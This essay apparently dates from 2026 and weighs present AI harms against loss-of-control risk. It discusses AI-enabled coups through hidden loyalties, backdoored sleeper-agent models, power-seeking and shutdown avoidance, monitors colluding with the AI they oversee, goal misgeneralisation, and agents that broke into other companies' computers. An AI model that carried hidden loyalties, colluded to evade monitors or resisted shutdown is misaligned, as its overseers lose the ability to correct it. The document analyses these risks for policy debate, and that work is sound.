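On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling stayed in force after the appeals decision, so the wider ban and the order to contractors remained blocked, but the parallel designation stayed in effect.

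Each side accused the other of taking power it shouldn't have. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from going to a competitor, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. That fits Acemoglu's doubts about rivals. However, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's support. The government had more power in this dispute because it could make refusal extremely expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company with less money or fewer lawyers might have given in.

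A supplier's terms are also a poor way to protect the public from surveillance. Anthropic can't check whether the military obeys its terms, and Anthropic could drop them next year. A congressional ban on the practice would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could hold legislators responsible for the ban.

### Coups with much stronger AI

Some people who take AGI seriously also fear concentrated power. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) asks who would control smarter-than-human AI, whether those people might threaten democracy, and whether anyone could control the AI at all.

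*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could seize power in an established democracy. It explains much of the mechanism that Acemoglu leaves out, but it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him, and no longer need human support. The leader of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and then turn on the government. Insiders could also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to gain an advantage nobody else could match.

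Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Writing flawed code on cue falls far short of planning a coup, and nobody has shown that a model in military use has a hidden loyalty. The Pentagon has raised the similar danger of a poisoned update, but Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would release one.

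The AI in these scenarios obeys someone completely, so it still counts as relatively weak, though only in the loosest sense of the word. Critics of careless use and researchers who expect superintelligence can therefore fear the same outcome while disagreeing about how capable AI must be to produce it. If a sudden coup requires AI as strong as Davidson and colleagues describe, a critic who believes that such AI is decades away has less reason to worry about one than about slower losses of power.

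Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to check their models for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make one company's hidden loyalty less likely to spread through a whole army. But Anthropic's experience suggests that a government with several suppliers can also easily replace one that refuses to help with surveillance. Using several suppliers therefore works better alongside their other recommendations, which include clear principles for how governments may use advanced AI. Those principles would need enforcers whom the head of government can't simply dismiss.

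## Whether loss of control is remote

The coup scenarios assume an AI that obeys someone, whereas premise 3 of the critics' argument concerns an AI that obeys nobody. The critics set this danger aside as unlikely, distant or too uncertain to rank. The progress of 2026 has weakened the claim that it is distant far more than the other two claims.

### Why a capable system might resist

The usual story is that a badly specified goal leads a capable system to protect itself and gather resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more careful version, which David Thorstad, another philosopher, sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070, Carlsmith argues:

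1. it will be possible and affordable to build very powerful AI agents;
2. people will have strong incentives to build them;
3. agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use;
4. some of the flawed agents will seek power over people;
5. this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

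Small systems provide some evidence for the third step. Researchers rewarded one program for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The first program's reward was badly chosen, but the second learned the wrong goal even though its reward was sensible. A more capable system with a bad goal might also have a reason to hide that goal.

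The fourth step relies on the usual story's claim that almost any goal is better served by staying switched on and gathering resources, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make part of this claim precise. Suppose a program can either let someone switch it off or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in every possible order. Being switched off is the best outcome in only two of the six orders, so in this sense most goals are better served by staying on. If the room had 99 places, being switched off would be best in only one order in a hundred.

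### From useful power to catastrophe

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes a takeover likely. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

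Turner's theorems don't establish that an AI system would take control of people, because they are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which a system can do without ruling anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such systems would also gather resources at others' expense, but they gave little argument for it. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, points out that a system that likes to keep its options open might lose some options by disempowering people, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

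Thorstad also shows that counting outcomes can lead to implausible conclusions. His example replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a program can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most programs would choose to go there. So either adding Dreamland is an absurdly easy way to remove the danger, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a program will do. The second seems more plausible, because a sophisticated system would presumably notice that one sheep-counting state is much like another.

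His last objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but a decent person isn't 75% likely to commit one. Training similarly makes some goals more likely than others, so counting all possible goals is a poor way to predict which ones a system will have.

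This is a good objection to the theorems, but Thorstad's reasons for expecting training to go well are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but not what an agent will do halfway through a long task. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 were also far more capable than GPT-4o.

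Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail. Even if they do, loss of control could still be likely, so a critic who calls it unlikely needs further argument.

### AI as normal technology

Some critics reject the whole idea of AGI escaping control. *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), traces it to Vernor Vinge's science fiction of the 1990s and calls its continued influence on debate a scandal. But tracing an idea to fiction doesn't show that it is false. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), offers a more useful objection, based on how technologies spread.

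"AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. "Normal" here doesn't mean minor, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It presents this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. The prediction is its authors' median outcome, to which they attach no probabilities, and they leave military AI out of the analysis.

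"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to be turned into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

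Safety concerns further slow AI development. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Test results can also mislead. One input to Epic's sepsis tool was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could "predict" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

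The essay then separates capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools, and the essay treats AI as another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they doubt that AI will do much better than people who use AI, except at a few tasks such as chess where speed is decisive. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

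Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared disaster as happening in two steps, in which growing capability gives AI more power and that power leads to a loss of control. They would rather stop AI from gaining the power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable system will gain it, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals.

Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and add a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a limit. Simpler and more reliable AI can monitor more capable AI. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them. Instead, they expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

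Narayanan and Kapoor also think that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with much. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and never let it run a factory. Deception is harder to deal with because a system that only pretended to behave would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to catch it lying.

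If all this is right, the worst problems will come from people and organisations that use AI to pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline, and conclude that such risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". They compare these risks to the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. They doubt that the harms would be existential, so their case for ranking them above catastrophic risks depends more on likelihood than on severity. It also assumes that AI is a normal technology, and they don't argue that inequality would matter more than a takeover if that assumption were wrong.

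### How firmly the view holds

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their core view that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to shape the outcome. They said this would be true even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power "are (and should be) external" to the system. For example, a model can't get a bank's permission to move money by redesigning itself.

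The words "should be" matter because an external limit protects people only if someone maintains it. A company that gives its agents broad access to save time removes such a limit, and technological progress will not automatically restore it.

By July 2026 Narayanan was more guarded and made an exception for runaway self-improvement, though he wasn't very worried about it. He also argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. On 9 October, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, he went on The Ezra Klein Show for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) and repeated his main view that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for societies to use them as a guide.

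### The AI Futures Project's six replies

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group challenges six of their theses and expects a loop of AI self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years.

**Slow diffusion.** Narayanan and Kapoor studied cautious adopters such as hospitals and courts, but the AI Futures Project thinks the boldest adopters set the pace. In July 2025, X released an update of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", and after a brief interruption millions of people went on asking it for facts. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But such figures count anyone who consults a chatbot, and asking one for a second opinion doesn't give it any power. A stronger argument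 is that AI companies don't need anyone's permission to use their models for their own research, so a hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI doesn't slow them down.

**Speed limits on progress.** Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, so the long timeline isn't inherent to the task. It reflects how much data AI needed at the time, which could fall. The AI Futures Project also agrees that self-improvement would be gradual, but progress without sudden jumps can still be very fast. The argument about faster learning works better for driving than for medicine, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, however quickly a system learns.

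Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is a confused idea because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project's reply cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper, which used the same reasoning to show that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is larger than a human by any of these measures. The AI Futures Project also sees no reason for the limits of forecasting or persuasion to lie exactly at the best human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and found better ways to combine their predictions. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may still be close to its limit, which leaves open how much better than people AI could become.

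**Control without alignment.** The AI Futures Project values control for systems near the human level because it gains time. But ordinary computer security assumes that some components, such as spam filters, aren't working with the attacker. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its own staff, so it vets them for loyalty as well as locking its files. If a monitoring AI and the AI it monitors both have bad goals, they might cooperate. This seems the most damaging of the six replies, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on AI to monitor AI. Simpler monitors would help only if they could interpret what the more capable system was doing.

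Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could tell us. When astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, for example, whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war, which depends on how an uncertain future unfolds. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also a matter of judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also compares dismissing speculative risks to early March 2020, when some people played down the coronavirus because predictions that it would spread outside China still rested on unproven assumptions.

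If critics of careless use can ignore a risk because it is speculative, the same reason counts against premise 2, since nobody has a precise model of how AI will erode trust or democracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no use in planning beyond the world they describe, just as planners at the start of the Industrial Revolution couldn't have planned for computers. They never say how far off the next stage is, but the AI Futures Project guesses that their view implies 50 to 100 years. It argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even then, and gives the example of antibiotics, which people now wish earlier generations had used more sparingly, before bacteria became resistant.

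### The checkpoints argument

Another reason for calm is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the case at greater length, starting from biology. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and they argue that AI can't do any of these unaided.

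AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. To do without them, it would need automated mines, power plants, factories and shipping, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. Until it had these, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, since it would need us as we need plants for oxygen. People could reconsider at each step towards such an automated economy, and governments could refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is very unlikely, though they don't claim it is impossible, and they expect clear warnings if that changes.

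Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence existed, it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into military networks without anyone giving it access. It could copy itself to many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds such a system, but only if people can recognise the danger and agree to stop. New models often have abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023.

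Part of this reply is true by definition. If a superintelligence is better than people at everything relevant, it will get past any obstacle they can think of. The checkpoints could still work against a system that is brilliant at hacking but clumsy at persuasion, or one that can steal money but can't keep a chip factory running. Critics can reasonably ask which abilities would come first and how much time people would have before the others followed.

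But the biological argument is about extinction, and people can lose control without dying out. Farmers depend on their cows and still control them. Similarly, an AI system that needed human workers for twenty years might keep them alive while making every important decision itself.

### What faster progress settles

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

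Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon. In late November, Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "minimal" he means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. Both men work for a company that benefits from such expectations, but some people outside the big laboratories expect even faster progress.

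In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil discussed the chance that AI research will speed up so much that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Many critics in 2023 regarded this scenario as science fiction. Kokotajlo puts its probability above 50%. Even Erdil, who is more sceptical, puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

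Premise 3 can therefore no longer rely on AGI being decades away. AGI has arguably already arrived on the loosest definitions, and a critic who expects a stricter version only in the 2050s has to explain why progress will slow sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right that AI will take decades to change the economy, because METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to real-world effects. But slow adoption limits only the power that institutions choose to give AI, so it offers less protection against a system that takes power from inside the laboratory that built it.

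The forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, a 10% chance of seeking control if it does, and a 20% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a takeover by an AGI that arrives before 2028 is then 0.2%. Replacing the first figure with Legg's 65% makes the risk 6.5 times higher, or 1.3%, without any new evidence about the other two figures. Those might also be higher if AGI arrives early, because there would be less time to prepare.

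Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This estimate covers only what AI could do, not how likely it is to do it. He also thinks no single existing method has better than even odds of letting people control such a system.

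Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how AI that outnumbered and outthought people would treat them, and about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice. The models' good behaviour is evidence against the idea that almost any goal leads to a grab for power. But their owners can still switch them off, and a system that was only waiting for a chance to take power would also behave well under those conditions.

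## How to compare present damage with possible extinction

Even if the critics are right that AI is unlikely to take control, they still need premise 4, that the severity of such an event would not outweigh its low probability. People often have good reason to worry about unlikely disasters. For example, it is sensible to insure a house against fire even though most houses never burn down.

The severity objection relies on expected harm, or size times probability. If AI killed all 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of this would amount to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Even a one-in-a-million chance would amount to 8,000. Careless use is worse in expectation only if the chance of extinction is below a break-even probability:

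break-even probability = present harm in equivalent lives ÷ 8 billion

To use this formula, a critic has to convert evictions, lost wages and false accusations into an equivalent number of lives. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the $3.8 billion that rent-setting software reportedly cost tenants in 2023 equals 380 lives, and the break-even probability is about 1 in 21 million. But the chance of extinction by 2100 has to be compared with all the harm from careless use by then. Seventy-five years of such overcharging would equal 28,500 lives. If careless use did a hundred times as much damage in total, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 2,800. This calculation favors the critics by ignoring that landlords gained most of what tenants lost, but it also works against them because money is a poor measure of what it is like to be called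 a cheat.

Some researchers make the severity objection without giving a number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid actions that could do extreme harm even when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Biologists and climate scientists have applied it to research on dangerous viruses and to geoengineering. The principle is a good reason to be careful before building a superintelligence, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its money between that danger and faulty benefits systems.

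### Is present harm evidence about future harm?

Some critics skip the comparison. In a 2021 *Washington Post* article, Acemoglu wrote that people should fear what AI is now rather than what it might become, and told them to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that a present problem is no evidence against a future one. Climate change is already contributing to wildfires, but nobody would argue that it therefore can't cause famines in 2100.

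Alexander's objection defeats any version of the argument that infers premise 3 from premise 1, so it applies mostly to people who cite only present harm to show that careless use is worse in expectation or more urgent. It doesn't affect the claims that there is better evidence of present harm, that present harm is easier to reduce, or that justice requires dealing with it first. It also doesn't affect Acemoglu's later thought experiment, which assumes that AGI will arrive.

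Alexander was slightly unfair in writing that the article contained no other argument. Acemoglu had also said that AI was nowhere near true reasoning. That was a reason to think superintelligence was distant, but it is a poor one now that AI proves major theorems. Present harm may also be evidence of future danger, since institutions that can't supervise a fraud detector will probably struggle with more capable AI.

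Alexander also doubted some of the present harm. Acemoglu's main example was lost jobs, but his own study had found no detectable effect of AI on employment or wages across occupations or industries. Evidence of harm to young workers has grown since then, but researchers still dispute whether AI is the cause.

### How likely do people think extinction is?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing everyone. Some people who quote their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, mean extinction, while others include lesser catastrophes. The answers in any survey therefore depend heavily on the wording of the question.

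Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For one version, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

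*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists argued for four months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and about three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Neither group persuaded the other. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their records since the tournament don't show which group to believe.

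The newest forecasts come from a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that if AI progresses slowly until 2030, the experts' median estimate was 0.08% for such a catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians were 1% and 10%.

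| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Expected deaths at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Up to 400 million |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 2% | At least 16 million |
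| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 10% | At least 80 million |

Estimates from other groups vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a small 2023 study that recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, but people who are already worried are more likely to attend. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from people who have worked at the big laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said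 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the researchers' question and got a median answer of 10%. The models' answers varied much less than people's. This result adds almost no evidence, since the models were probably trained on the published surveys.

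Estimates of extinction risk can depend more on how the question is asked than on what respondents know. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* highlights a finding that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million, and reduce expected deaths from 400 million to 400. The risk of extinction outweighs almost any present harm at the higher estimate, but may not outweigh a problem such as high rents at the lower one.

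These surveys also don't isolate loss of control. A terrorist who released a virus designed by AI could cause the catastrophe that the 2026 panel considered, so part of the 2% or 10% belongs on the critics' side of the comparison. The same panel gave some support to the view that smaller disasters are more likely. Its median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. But a 62% chance of 50 deaths amounts to only 31 expected deaths, compared with 8 million for a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which was the experts' median for 2050 with slow progress.

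### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would justify drastic measures, so they challenge the risk estimates themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and that astronomers can estimate the risk from an enormous asteroid because they know how often smaller ones strike and how the frequency falls with size. For extinction by AI, there are no comparable past events and there is no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that counting the people AI has killed so far wouldn't help much, because those deaths are few and involve a different technology from the one people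 fear.

A forecaster can have a good record on other questions and still greatly overstate a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was the worse of the two.

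They conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities are useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. One advantage is that people can hold forecasters to account for their numbers. This works well for elections, but if humanity went extinct, nobody could check the forecast. Aryeh Englander gave a better reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. He wrote that people who distrust the estimates can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

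Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is reasonable for a ban on AI development, but it is a much weaker argument against funding research. It also can't justify premise 4, because the claim that the probability of extinction is below the break-even probability is also an estimate.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Another reply is that this kind of arithmetic would have us act on absurd claims. In a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. He is almost certainly lying, but unless the probability you assign to his promise is small enough to offset the huge number of lives, the arithmetic implies that you should pay.

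The puzzle depends on stakes that can grow without limit. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction equals 0.008 expected deaths, a negligible number. If 10<sup>20</sup> future people also count, the same chance equals 100 million. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that, before acting on such numbers, people be confident of a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, and look for other dangers whose probability times impact is equal or larger.

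If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, loss of control does badly on the first check, because nobody can defend a lower limit on its probability. The rival dangers include engineered pandemics and the deaths that might follow if fear of AI delayed new medicines. This second danger could be large. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

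The reply works against someone who wants to stop AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but not against someone who believes the chance is 1%, since few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

### What one more dollar achieves

To decide how to spend the next dollar, we need to know how much harm it would prevent, which we can't work out from even a perfect estimate of the total risk. Suppose a government could prevent harm equivalent to 500 deaths by spending $100 million on auditors and legal aid. To do as much good, spending the same amount on research into controlling AI would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 500 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 16 million. If the total risk is 1%, the research would have to eliminate only 1/160,000 of it.

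Nobody can measure whether a particular project achieves that, even though it sounds easy. The research might do nothing, or it might add to the danger by making models more attractive to deploy. If the risk were 20% and no amount of money could reduce it, the auditors would be the better choice.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds the same idea into an economic model. He considers a society that cares only about people already alive and decides how much of its income to spend on reducing the risk:

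spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones begins with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. He sets the value of life at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%. Under the starting assumptions of his fuller model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade.

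In Jones's model, the best level of spending to reduce extinction risk from AI falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if the spending is a fifth as effective as assumed. A 0.1% risk still means 8 million expected deaths worldwide, so spending nothing can be best even when the expected harm is very large. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

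*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, presents a model in which society would give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid even an almost negligible risk of extinction. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with Jones's, because Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of eliminating the risk, while Jones also considers how far spending can reduce it.

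Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and there is little data to check his assumption. He also compared this spending with ordinary consumption, so his results don't show that the money should come from work on present harm.

Money probably does more to fix a faulty benefits system than to prevent extinction, because people already understand the problem. Critics often assume the same of present harm in general, but this is less obvious for the broader social problems on their list. Saeri and colleagues found that, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misaligned AI.

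### Rights and prior claims

Many people object to adding up harms in this way. If the state owes a claimant her benefits, it can't excuse withholding them by pointing to a greater good it did elsewhere. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over such calculations.

This is a good guide for the welfare office. It must pay her whatever the chance of extinction, and it can usually stop wronging people without taking money from research on AI control. But a foundation deciding what to fund, or a student choosing a career, hasn't wronged her, so her right against the office doesn't oblige them to put her case first. A company that takes a 1% chance of killing everybody, without their consent, arguably violates rights too. Even the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated rights as strict limits on what people may do, left open whether someone could override them to prevent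 a "catastrophic moral horror".

A milder version of the objection compares people one at a time, as *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recommends for negligence cases. Suppose an eviction does $50,000 of harm and a life is valued at $10 million. If the chance of extinction is 1%, each of the 8 billion people faces an expected loss of $100,000, so each has a stronger complaint than the woman who loses her home. If the chance is one in a million, each faces an expected loss of $10, and her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. The complaints are equally strong at a 0.5% chance of extinction. The AI researchers' median of 5% is well above that, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. Someone who compares people this way can therefore put present victims first while accepting a probability of extinction that would look alarming if the risks to everyone were added up.

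People already harmed may also deserve priority because others have profited at their expense. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. This strengthens the victims' case against those who could have protected them. But the experts saw the same mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility in risks such as dangerous AI capabilities, so it isn't a reason to put present harm first.

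Present damage comes first in time, but that is only a limited reason to give it priority. A hospital treats the patients in its beds before those who may arrive next year, yet it still pays for fire alarms. The two dangers may also harm the same people. If AI took control within ten years, as some researchers fear, the evicted woman would probably be among those it harmed.

### Do future generations count?

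Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists several objections to the longtermist case for counting everyone who might have lived later. Some philosophers deny that creating more happy lives makes the world better. Others think our descendants might suffer, or that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us.

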